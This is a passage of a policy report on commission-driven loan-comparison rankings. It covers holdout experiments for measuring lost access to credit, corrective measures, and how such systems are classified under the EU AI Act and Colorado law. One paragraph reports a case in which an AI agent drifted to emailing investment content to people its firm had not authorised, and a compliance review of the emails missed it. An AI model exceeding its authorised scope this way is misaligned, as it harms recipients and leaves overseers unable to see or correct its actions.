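The groups don't have to be the same size. If 5 percent of visitors see the reference ranking, the company needs about 1,840 people in that group and 35,000 in the other. On a site with 10,000 visitors a month, that takes almost four months. If 20 percent see it, the company needs about 2,100 people in the reference group, which takes about one month.

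The company should count loans from any lender, because its own records exaggerate the effect. Suppose 10 percent of the reference group borrow through the site and 3 percent elsewhere, while 6 percent of the live group borrow through the site and 6 percent elsewhere. The site's records show a fall of 4 points, but total borrowing falls from 13 to 12 percent, so the access effect is −1 point. The company can survey visitors after 60 days or, with their consent, check their credit files. If 40 percent answer the survey, it has to contact 8,000 people per group to get 3,200 answers, and people who found a loan may be more or less willing to answer than those who didn't.

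Borrowers in the two groups can also affect each other. If a lender buys only 50 leads a day, every lead from the reference group leaves one fewer place for the live group. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a similar problem on the job platform Wantedly Visit, which ran a four-week test with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The researchers randomised recruiters but measured whether job seekers left the platform, so one job seeker could encounter recruiters from both groups. A loan site avoids that mismatch by randomising and measuring the same borrowers, though it still has to reserve part of each lender's budget for each group. The Wantedly Visit analysis also adjusted for 14 facts recorded before the test, which made its estimate more precise, and a loan site could do the same with credit scores.

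Effects can take a long time to appear. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of experiments in industry, the music service Pandora found that the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Borrowers use a loan site less often than listeners use a music service, but they too may learn that the site has nothing for them and stop coming. A permanent holdout would detect this change, which a four-week test would miss.

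### Choosing the reference ranking

The access effect depends on the reference, so the company should choose the reference before seeing any results and write it in the purpose record. To detect function creep, the natural choice is the ranking that was running when the company signed the record. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 2025 Netflix experiment with this design, in which a control group kept the old recommendation system while other members received each improvement.

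An old ranking is a poor reference if it already favoured the lenders that paid most. Suppose 8 percent of people obtain a loan under the live ranking, 8.3 percent under last year's version and 10 percent under a list of willing lenders ordered by cost to the borrower. A company that compares the live ranking only with last year's will report that access fell by 0.3 percentage points, even though access is 2 points lower than it would be under the list ordered by cost.

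The company should therefore run both references if it has enough visitors. Comparing the live ranking with last year's version shows how far the system has moved, and comparing it with the list ordered by cost shows how well it serves its recorded purpose. Engineers have to freeze the old formula but keep its data current, since a list with last year's interest rates and closed lenders would make the live ranking look better than it is.

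### Whether the experiment is fair to borrowers

A holdout adds little experimentation to a loan site that tests new page designs, because the site already shows different lists to different people. This matters because people may object to experiments on borrowers who need money. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers varied which titles Netflix recommended to eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks. This changed how prominently titles appeared about as much as the company's routine tests do.

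A bad loan can cost a borrower thousands of dollars, while a bad film only wastes an evening, so a loan site needs a stricter limit than a film site. It should use only a reference ranking that it would be willing to show to everyone. That rules out a random order, which might put a loan at 30 percent interest above one at 10 percent.

The greater danger is continuing the test after the answer is clear. If the live ranking lowers access by 2 percentage points, about 700 fewer of the 35,000 people who see it during the test obtain a loan. On a site with 10,000 monthly visitors, each further month adds about 200 to that number. The company should decide in advance when it will look at the results and what it will change if the effect is large. It should not check every week and stop at the first bad figure, because testing five times at the 5 percent level raises the chance of a false alarm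 to about 14 percent.

Internal approval can also delay the experiment. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that an organisation could take months to approve even studies exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. A company can reduce the delay by approving a standing holdout once, with fixed limits, instead of approving a new study for every release.

### How monitoring can miss the change

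Suppose a new setting lowers the chance of getting a loan from 10 to 6 percent for the 5 percent of visitors who have short credit histories, and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall rate falls only from 10 to 9.8 percent, and detecting that drop would take about 350,000 people per group. If the company analyzes people with short histories separately, it needs only about 720 of them per group, or about 14,400 visitors per group in total.

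The company has to know which groups to look at. An engineer told Yan and colleagues that it was impossible to look through thousands of groups, and that most of the data were too sparse. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 groups that the ranking does not affect. It is more practical to name a few groups in the purpose record, such as people with short credit histories and people asking for small loans, and to make the holdout large enough to test them.

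Clicks can mislead the company too. If a new design raises the share of visitors who click from 20 to 24 percent while the share who obtain a loan falls from 10 to 8 percent, a report on clicks will show success. Companies often use quick measures in place of slow ones, as Netflix does when it treats plays and thumbs-up ratings as signs that members will stay. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, companies generally judged such measures by whether they moved in the same direction as the slow result. That is a low standard for a loan site, which also needs to know how many fewer people obtained loans.

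The buyer's use of the output is harder to see, because it happens in another company. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that sent emails about investment returns. Every email was correct, but the agent was no longer sending them to the people the firm had authorised. A compliance officer who read the emails would have found nothing wrong, because the change was visible only in the sequence of database queries that produced them. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a sample of ranked leads will find accurate scores but won't learn that a lender has begun to reject everyone below a certain score.

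The contract can require buyers to report how many leads they refused and why. Without such a clause, a company may never find out. For example, the two British directories of travel insurers for people with medical conditions receive no reports on whether the people they send to insurers get cover. The company can also send a random share of leads without the score and compare refusal rates for leads sent with and without it.

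A company can also meet a fairness target by levelling down, which means showing everyone less. Meta's Variance Reduction System for housing ads could do this. The remedy is to set a minimum level for each group as well as a maximum gap between groups.

### Comparing the corrections

When monitoring finds that a ranking shuts people out, the company can correct it in several ways. Borrower Y, for example, has poor credit and sees only an ad for debt settlement. Lender A would approve 5 percent of people like Y, lender B 2 percent, and a credit union that pays the site nothing would approve them all. The table assumes that Y clicks on each loan 10 percent of the time and that showing one item does not reduce clicks on the others.

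| Correction | What Y sees | Y's chance of a loan | Site's expected income from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Debt-settlement ad | 0% | $3.00 |
| Remove payment from the score and drop the minimum | Credit union, lender A, lender B | 10.7% | $1.70 |
| Flat fee of $200 per loan, with the $2 minimum kept | Debt-settlement ad | 0% | $3.00 |
| Guarantee display of lenders with at least a 20% chance of approval | Credit union, debt-settlement ad | 10% | $3.00 |
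| Notice with a link to a neutral list of lenders | Debt-settlement ad, link | Depends on how many people use the link | $3.00 |

Removing payment from the score also means removing it from the training label and the display rules. A model trained to predict revenue will still favour lenders that pay more, even if the final formula doesn't include payment.

The best evidence on payment comes from human brokers. Robles-Garcia (2020), in *Competition and Incentives in Mortgage Markets*, studied all British mortgages from 2015 and 2016. Lenders paid brokers £720 per sale on average, and an extra £100 was associated with a 2 percent rise in the lender's market share with that broker. This suggests that payment influenced the brokers' advice.

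Robles-Garcia then simulated a ban on these payments, and consumer welfare fell by 25 percent. Arranging mortgages with small new banks cost brokers more, and the banks could no longer compensate them for it. Brokers therefore cut their agreements with those banks by 72 percent, although the banks charged borrowers less. A simulated cap on commission at 0.4 percent of the loan instead raised consumer surplus (the value borrowers get beyond what they pay) by at least 10 percent.

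A ban on payment goes further than removing payment from the ranking score, because a site that ignores payment when it orders the list can still collect it. Dealing with small lenders probably also takes less extra work for software than for a human broker. In the simulation, brokers raise their fees to borrowers enough to keep the same profit per sale, which a free website might not do. The simulation is therefore more a warning against banning payment than an argument against ignoring it in the ranking.

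Flat fees stop a site from favouring the lender that pays most, since all lenders pay the same. The FCA's *Motor finance discretionary commission models and consumer credit commission disclosure* (2019) examined about 1,000 British car loans. Some contracts let the broker earn more commission by raising the borrower's interest rate. Under one such contract, higher commission on a typical four-year, £10,000 loan was associated with about £1,100 in extra interest. There was no such link under flat fees.

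The FCA estimated that borrowers across the market paid around £500 million a year extra under the discretionary contracts. It expected a ban to save them about £165 million, a third of that, and acknowledged that some borrowers might pay more under flat fees. The ban took effect in January 2021, and the FCA has since collected data that can help to test the £165 million forecast. According to the FCA's *Consumer Redress Scheme for Motor Finance Technical Annex 1* (2025), the data cover 235,228 loans from before the ban and 210,242 from after it.

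Flat fees alone don't help borrower Y, however. At $200 per loan, lender A's offer is worth $1 to the site and lender B's is worth 40 cents, so both stay below the minimum. Y gains only if the credit union agrees to pay the fee. Its offer would then be worth $20 to the site and go to the top of the list.

Guaranteed display helps Y directly and costs the site little if the page has room. If the credit union takes the place of the debt-settlement ad, the site loses $3 for each person like Y. The rule has to guarantee a position as well as a listing, because an offer on page three helps Y little more than one that does not appear.

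The British travel insurance directories are the closest real example. The FCA requires them to include only firms that cover serious medical conditions and to list those firms without favouring any. The FCA's *Post implementation review of the travel insurance signposting rules* (2024) found that the directories complied. Insurers estimated that they turned down only 1 to 5 percent of people who came through the directories, which suggests that a list of suitable providers can be accurate. But several insurers had listed more than one brand, which could bring them more customers, and the FCA considered tightening its definition. A loan site should guarantee one place per lender, not per brand.

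The cheapest correction is to notify people who are shown nothing. In Britain, a travel insurer must direct customers to a directory of insurers if it declines them because of a medical condition, and in some other cases, such as when the condition adds £100 or more to the price. In the year to June 2023, the directories had 312,000 online visitors. About 51 percent clicked through to an insurer, and 13.4 percent of those clicks led to a sale. That came to about 21,000 policies, compared with the 32,600 that the Financial Conduct Authority had expected.

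*FCA reforms help 21,000 more travellers get cover*, an article in the trade publication ITIJ, reports that the FCA has credited its rules with 21,000 insurance sales. The FCA's review makes a weaker claim, because it had no control group and some of the buyers might have found the same insurer anyway. It also cites a survey by the consumer group Which?, in which only about 21 percent of directory users came because an insurer sent them. Most found the directories through internet searches, the press or people they knew. If the buyers were like those surveyed, insurers' notices led to only about 4,400 of the 21,000 sales.

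Wording and placement affect how many people use such a notice. The FCA found that one firm told customers it was giving the referral to meet an FCA rule and that they could continue with the firm instead. Other firms put the link in an FAQ section. A loan site should show the notice where the loans would have been and state plainly that other lenders may accept the customer.

The site also needs a different trigger for the notice. A travel insurer knows when it has declined someone, but a loan site can hide every loan without declining anyone, so its software should show the notice whenever a page contains no loans.

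The company can test any of these corrections by giving it to a random half of the people it affects. Suppose 5 percent of people who see no loan on the site get one elsewhere, and the company hopes that a notice will raise this to 7 percent. The test needs about 2,200 people in each half, which will take 11 months if 4 percent of the site's 10,000 monthly visitors see no loan.

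## Classifying a ranking system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is meant for. A company's own tests may show that its loan list now keeps some people from borrowing, but that finding would not by itself put the list in a higher class. The provider is the business that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is a business that uses one, and a loan site that builds its own ranking is both.

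The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists four levels of risk. The law bans systems at the top level. High-risk systems, one level down, are legal, but their providers must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Few or no requirements apply at the two lowest levels. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

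### When the high-risk rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the group that includes credit and insurance, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A separate Digital Omnibus proposal on data protection, which the EU is still negotiating, could change Article 22 of the GDPR.

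Lawmakers explained in the preamble that technical standards and national supervision had both fallen behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm memo. The duties will therefore start even if the other standards are late.

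The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how to classify a system. The Commission released the draft on May 19, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), and the consultation closed on June 23 (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). On July 30, Mayer Brown (2026) still called the guidelines a draft, although the Commission had already adopted its separate guidelines on transparency. An assessor should check for a final version before relying on any paragraph. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

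### Five questions in order

1. Is it an AI system?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Does Annex III of the Act list that purpose?
4. If so, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the system profile people, which removes the exemption?

The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model trained to predict clicks or approvals qualifies, but a fixed rule such as Redfin's old minimum home price probably does not, so an estate agency could use one to deny service to whole neighbourhoods without the Act applying.

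The provider's own materials, including instructions for use, sales and promotional materials, public statements and technical documentation, determine a system's intended purpose. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A general AI assistant that can assess borrowers could therefore be high-risk, even though a loan list with a carefully worded description is not.

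Annex III names eight areas, including employment and essential services, and lists specific uses within each. The list is closed, so a use that is just as harmful as a listed one is outside it until the Commission adds it.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improving the result of work a person has already finished
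- detecting patterns in people's past decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files

A ranking system will seldom qualify for an exemption from high-risk classification under Article 6(3). Under the draft guidelines, a system that assigns a score or ranking to the data does not count as performing a narrow procedural task, and one that produces a specific recommendation about a case does not count as performing a preparatory task.

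The fifth question usually rules out the exemption anyway. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her economic situation, interests or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but predicting whether a lender will approve someone is. Profiling only removes the exemption from a system whose purpose is on the list; it does not itself make a system high-risk. For most rankings, the classification therefore depends on the second and third questions.

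According to the European Commission, a provider cannot make a system low-risk under the AI Act just by requiring a human to take part. The human's role can matter only as evidence that the system qualifies for one of the four exemptions. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company can argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision.

### What counts as assessing creditworthiness

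Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. In the draft, evaluating creditworthiness means assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. A credit score represents the result and may be a number, a ranking or a label.

A system can be high-risk even if the business that runs it is not the one that uses the score. The draft's example is a credit agency that passes scores to others, who decide whether to grant a loan or access to housing. SCHUFA works this way, so its system would be high-risk however much weight a particular bank gives the score, whereas the CJEU's ruling on SCHUFA depended on how heavily lenders relied on the score.

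Several related systems are outside point 5(b):

| System | Class under the draft | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets interest rates using a credit score from another system | Not high-risk | Assessing creditworthiness and setting the price in one integrated process |
| Sorts customers to make personalised marketing offers | Not high-risk | The sorting plays a part in assessing creditworthiness |
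| Tells applicants how their answers may affect their chance of approval | Not high-risk | The tool becomes part of the credit assessment |
| Detects fraud in loan applications | Not high-risk | Fraud detection is no longer the main purpose |
| Assesses people only for travel loans or premium credit cards | Not high-risk | The same system also assesses them for essential credit, such as a mortgage |

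In the last case, the provider must show the authorities that it intended the system only for non-essential services. The Commission also excludes assessments of companies. A loan to a company falls outside point 5(b) even if the lender assesses the owner who backs it, because the company is the main beneficiary.

### Life and health insurance

Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission interprets this to include systems that do only one of the two. Pricing alone can therefore make an insurance system high-risk, although it cannot make a credit system high-risk.

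Risk assessment here means evaluating a person's risk to decide whether to offer cover and on what terms. It can occur at any step towards a policy, including steps that end in a denial. The draft interprets health insurance broadly to include accident and sickness cover and private long-term care insurance. It also places personal pension products and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies, within point 5(c). Software that handles claims or helps design products falls outside this point if it does not assess or price individuals.

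Motor and home insurance fall outside point 5(c), as the Commission expressly states. An insurer's own model for pricing car insurance is therefore not high-risk under this point, even if it charges drivers more because of where they were born.

### When several harmless parts make one system

Under paragraph 75 of the Commission's draft, separate programs count as one system if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about someone. A lender therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its credit-scoring software into one program that collects applicants' payment records, a second that marks warning signs, and a third that sorts applicants by the number of marks.

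The imaginary loan site also has several parts. One model predicts clicks, another forecasts approvals, and a fixed rule sets the minimum payment for display. Together they determine whether borrower Y sees any loan. Under paragraph 77, a system whose intended purpose does not include a listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" on the basis of that list. This qualifies the first sentence of paragraph 75, which, read alone, might seem to make the combination high-risk because of its effect.

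Paragraphs 75 and 77 are consistent if paragraph 75 determines how many systems there are and paragraph 77 determines the class of each. Paragraph 75 supports this reading because it goes on to make the combined system high-risk where its parts are configured for a listed use. The site's three parts are therefore one system, which is high-risk only if its purpose is on the list. A regulator could argue that the words "joint outputs" introduce a test based on the system's effects. That argument is weaker because the Act itself refers to systems "intended to be used" for credit assessment, and guidelines cannot change the Act.

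The Commission's draft comes closer to a test of effects in its chapter on jobs, where analysing applications counts as filtering if it influences who reaches the next stage. Software that compares business bids is normally outside the list, but it is included if it in practice excludes a self-employed bidder. The draft has no similar wording for borrowers, so an assessor can apply these passages to them only by analogy.

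### Three systems classified

| Question | Commission-ranked loan list | Housing-ad delivery model | Motor-insurance comparison ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes, if a trained model predicts clicks or approvals | Yes | Yes, if it uses a trained model, but probably not if it only sorts by price |
| Intended purpose? | Helping visitors compare loans | Showing ads to users likely to respond | Helping drivers compare policies |
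| In Annex III? | Probably not | No | No |
| Exemption? | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Profiles people? | Yes, which would remove the exemption if the purpose were listed | Yes, but this doesn't matter | Often, but this doesn't matter |
| Class | Probably not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

**The loan list** is the hardest of the three to classify because it forecasts approvals. If the site expects lenders to approve X more often than Y because of their credit histories, its forecast ranks people much as a credit score would. A credit score can be a ranking or a label, so a regulator could argue that the site has produced one.

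The site could reply that it predicts what the lender will do, not whether Y will repay, and that it uses the forecast only to choose which offers to show. It could add that the lender assesses each applicant itself. The draft supports the site's position, since it excludes both personalised offers and tools that tell applicants their chance of approval. A badge showing "approval odds" to the borrower alone would probably be excluded for the same reason.

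The answer changes if the site gives lenders a score to help them decide whom to accept, because the site is then in much the same position as the credit agency in the draft's example. A lead seller that uses AI to underwrite for its lenders falls under point 5(b) from the start. A sales presentation that promises lenders "only borrowers who can repay" is also evidence of the site's intended purpose, whatever its website tells borrowers.

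**The housing-ad delivery model** is not high-risk under Annex III because none of the uses listed there covers advertising homes. Point 5(b) covers housing only when someone uses a credit assessment to decide who gets a home, and the delivery model predicts clicks rather than ability to pay.

Point 4(a), however, expressly covers systems that place targeted job ads. The European Commission explains that these ads determine who learns of a vacancy, and it treats any such system as high-risk if it relies on profiling. The audits of Facebook suggest that housing ads also determine who hears about a flat. But a platform that used the same model for both would have high-risk duties for the job ads but not for the housing ads.

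The Commission also classifies an online platform as high-risk if it ranks self-employed people for customers who need a task done, because the ranking determines which of them customers see. The high-risk rules therefore protect an electrician whom the platform never shows to customers, but they probably do not protect a borrower whom a site never shows a loan.

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, has supervised AI systems built into these platforms. The office looks first at the platform's own risk assessment, which an assessor can check for any discussion of housing ads.

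The motor-insurance ranking remains outside the Act's high-risk list even if it leaves a driver with no affordable quote. But if she wants to pay monthly and the software assesses whether she will keep up the payments, point 5(b) may cover that assessment. If the same site also offers health insurance, a model that assesses visitors' health to determine which policies they can get may fall under point 5(c).

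### What can change the class later

Several of the Act's provisions could apply after a system is in use. When a ranking has gradually come to control who gets a service, the main question is whether any of these provisions requires someone to check for that change.

| Provision | What it requires | Would a slow, undeclared change trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | Someone else changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one | Only if someone can show that the purpose changed |
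| Article 72 | The provider monitors a high-risk system after release | No, if the system was not high-risk at the start |
| Article 80 | An authority checks a provider's claim that a listed system is exempt | Possibly for an exempt system, but not for one the provider considers unlisted |
| Article 7 | The Commission adds a use to Annex III | No, because this changes the class of a whole kind of system |
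| Article 111 | The design of an older high-risk system changes significantly | Unclear if the changes are small |

Article 25 applies when a business buys a ranking tool for marketing and starts using it to screen borrowers. That business becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can avoid this duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

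Article 25 fits less well when a lender buys only the scores. A lender that starts to refuse everyone in the lowest tier of a system like Moloney's has given the output a new use, but it may never have operated the system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle who is responsible. If the loan site changes what its ranking is for, Article 25 adds little, because the site is already the provider and has to classify its own system correctly. If staff come to rely more on the ranking, or the other ways to reach a lender disappear, nobody has modified the system's purpose.

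Article 72 requires monitoring that could reveal function creep, but only for high-risk systems. According to Steptoe, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027. Article 27 similarly requires some deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) explains that they must update the assessment if relevant elements change. A deployer that followed this rule might notice function creep, but a site outside the high-risk class has no assessment to update.

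Article 80 lets authorities investigate a provider that has used an Article 6(3) exemption. They can order it to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. Providers must document each exemption and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed ending the registration duty, but Paul Weiss reports that lawmakers kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. A provider that considers its system outside Annex III doesn't have to register it, so an authority would not find the loan list in the database. The authority could still question the provider's account of the list's purpose, but it would need a complaint or an outside audit to find the list.

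Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the list if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other factors, whether people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out. This is similar to asking whether a borrower can reach the product another way. Housing ads and motor insurance could both qualify as part of access to essential services. The Commission must review the list every year.

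The fifth provision covers systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, which under the draft must comply only if their design later changes significantly. One passage still gives the old cut-off of August 2, 2026, while another uses the date the rules apply, which would now be December 2, 2027. For a credit-scoring system released before the cut-off, a new training label might count as a significant change, while ten small adjustments to the minimum score might not, even if together they exclude more people. The draft does not explain how to add up small changes.

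### The case for and against intended purpose

If function creep is as hard to notice as Koops argues, a provider who tests a system by its stated purpose will miss it, because the provider applies the test before release and may not notice when to apply it again. If creep is also as normal as the AI Now Institute argues, the Act's assumption that a provider can describe a system's use in advance is wrong even in ordinary cases.

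The provider also writes the description and has a reason to keep it narrow. The European Commission reduces this problem by reading all the provider's materials together, so a company cannot easily describe the system differently to lenders and regulators. This doesn't help if every document describes a comparison tool and only the tool's effect has changed.

The best argument for classifying systems by intended purpose is that a provider can know it before release. How much hiding a loan reduces access to credit depends on how many people look elsewhere, so a rule based only on effects could put identical software in different classes in two markets. A site could then become high-risk because a competitor closed, even though the site itself had not changed. The Commission also wants classification to be uniform across member states and wants to spare most systems the cost of compliance.

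An authority can also check a system's purpose more easily than its effect on access. It can read a sales presentation in an afternoon, while measuring the effect can take several months and thousands of visitors.

These are good reasons for classifying a new system by its purpose, but not for leaving it in the same class for years without checking what it does. The Act could keep its present test for new systems and use another trigger for those already in use. Until it does, anyone who wants the authorities to treat a loan list as high-risk will need a document, such as a contract that lets lenders refuse people by score. Measurements showing that the list affects people's access to loans can give an authority a reason to ask for that document.

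## Classifying a ranking system under Colorado and California law

In Colorado, whether a loan list is high-risk depends on how the system's output affects a decision about a person, so a site cannot determine the classification by calling its list a comparison tool. In the EU, the classification depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose.

Colorado also started with a high-risk class. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a 2024 law was intended to protect consumers from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems in consequential decisions. Before it took effect, legislators replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law mainly provides rights to notice, explanation and review.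 It omits the old law's impact assessments, risk-management programs and duty of reasonable care, according to *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. Duties under California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027.

### The Colorado test

An assessor has to answer four questions:

1. Is the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT)?
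2. Does it concern a covered domain, such as lending?
3. Is there a consequential decision?
4. Does the software's output materially influence that decision?

Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a ranking, score or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that a tool can count as ADMT without deciding anything on its own. It also doesn't need to learn or infer anything, so a fixed minimum payment could be ADMT if the site applies it to personal data. That rule would probably fall outside the EU's definition of AI.

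The statute excludes technology that gives consumers information or recommendations in plain language, provided that it is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and that an acceptable use policy prohibits using it for them. A general AI assistant could meet both conditions more easily than one advertised as a way to find out who will lend to you.

In Colorado, the covered domains include lending, insurance, and the lease or purchase of homes. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) limit financial and lending services to a short list, which includes loans, deposit accounts and installment plans but not debt settlement. The debt settlement advertisement that borrower Y saw would therefore not count as a lending service, but the loans she didn't see would.

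A consequential decision is a "decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates to her access to, eligibility for or selection for a covered domain, among other things. The word "action" makes the definition broad enough that it plausibly covers hiding every loan from Y. It also covers differences in price or terms, but only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A borrower who sees only loans at 30 percent interest would have to show that she couldn't afford them, or that the price kept her from getting a loan in some other way.

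To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". On their own, those words describe commission ranking well.

### Two readings of the product-recommendation exclusion

The difficulty is in the list of things that are not consequential decisions. Most of the exclusions that could matter to a loan site have a condition attached, but one does not:

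| What the statute excludes | Condition |
|---|---|
| Low-stakes or routine processes, such as administrative routing | They do not materially influence access, eligibility or pricing |
| Summarising or organising information for human review | The system produces no score, ranking or prediction that materially influences the outcome |
| Narrow procedural tasks | They do not predict anything about a consumer or materially influence a decision |
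| Advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search and content moderation | None |

On the site's reading, a loan list is a set of product recommendations, so it is never a consequential decision, whatever its effect. Legislators attached conditions to the neighbouring exclusions, which suggests that they left this one unconditional on purpose. The word "differentiated" also supports this reading, because a list that shows borrower X two loans and borrower Y none differs from person to person. Material influence matters only if there is a consequential decision to influence. The words "ranking" and "recommending" would still matter for software that ranks people for a lender, a landlord or an employer.

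**The borrower's reading** is that the exclusion protects only the act of recommending products. The site forecast that lenders would reject Y, removed their offers, and recommended no loan, so on this reading the exclusion does not apply. If that counted as a product recommendation, a lender could put its own application form behind a page of "recommended loans", show nothing to the people it rejects, and avoid the law. The borrower can also point to the conditions that the definition of ADMT places on recommendations, which would have little effect if every product recommendation were already exempt.

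A comparison site can answer that it has no loan to refuse, whereas a lender that rejects an applicant makes a decision whatever it calls the page. The site can add that the conditions in the definition of ADMT still matter for recommendations that aren't about products, such as which public benefit to apply for.

The site's reading seems stronger when someone sees a list of several loans in a commission-driven order, but the borrower's is stronger when the page is empty. This is especially so if the site invited her to "see what you qualify for" and then told her that no lender matched her profile, because that is an answer about her eligibility. An assessor should save the wording of the form and the results page as well as the offers.

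A lead seller has more trouble with the exclusion than a comparison site does, because a ping tree picks a lender for a borrower without recommending anything to her. The seller could say that it is routing her form, but the exclusion for administrative routing applies only if the routing doesn't materially influence access. The seller would have to argue that the whole operation is marketing.

### What borrower Y would get

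| | Under the site's reading | Under the borrower's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When she fills in the form | Nothing | A clear notice that the site uses ADMT, which can be a link near the form |
| Within 30 days of the result | Nothing | A plain description of the decision and the software's role, a way to ask for details of the system and its data, and an explanation of her rights |
| If she asks | Nothing | Instructions for obtaining and correcting her data, and human review if it is commercially reasonable |

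The August draft would require the explanation to give the principal reasons for the outcome, not just refer to the company's internal policies. For lender A, the site would have to tell Y, for example, that it forecast a 5 percent chance of approval and so expected to earn $1.50 from showing her the loan, less than its $2 minimum.

That would be true but would leave out the main cause, the missing credit union. The draft's examples of reasons are all facts about the consumer, such as her credit score or income, so a site could easily give a reason about Y without mentioning its own business model.

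The value of human review also depends on whether it corrects this omission. If a reviewer restores the offers from lenders A and B and Y applies to both, her chance of getting a loan is about 7 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.98), assuming the lenders decide independently. If the reviewer also tells her about the credit union, she will almost certainly get a loan. The statute requires a reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and doesn't default to the system's output. It doesn't specify whether the reviewer of a ranking must consider lenders that the site never listed.

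The site may also argue that review isn't commercially reasonable because it expected to earn $3 from Y, and ten minutes of a trained employee's time costs more than that. Y can ask the site to correct a wrong entry in her credit history, but the statute doesn't require it to correct a prediction or score.

She cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must generally notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. State discrimination law still applies under either reading, and complying with the notice rules is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

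### The draft rules on material influence

The statute lets the attorney general adopt rules clarifying what "materially influence" means. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August with the draft rules, proposed two standards for deciding when a factor is trivial. Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is trifling or incidental, and it doesn't become trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it isn't substantial, and it may be trivial if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

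The choice of standard matters most when a lender uses a ranking alongside its own data. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 low-tier leads in a system like Moloney's, but would refuse 85 of them without seeing the tier. Standard 1 would probably cover the lender. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that its own credit data played a much larger role, and the ten people refused because of the tier might never learn about it.

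Both standards start from a presumption of material influence. It applies when an output "constrains an option set, sets a threshold", or produces a ranking, score or similar inference, and three other things are true:

- The output concerns the person the decision is about.
- The decision-maker reviewed it, or used it to screen the data available.
- The outcome is consistent with it.

The opening words closely fit the site's $2 minimum. But the presumption is written for a decision-maker who receives the output, and on the loan site only Y sees the list. The presumption therefore fits a lender that looks at a lead's tier much better than it fits a site that hides a loan. It also does not settle the scope of the product-recommendation exclusion. The attorney general could clarify that exclusion under his general rulemaking power, but the August draft defines neither "differentiated product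 recommendations" nor "search".

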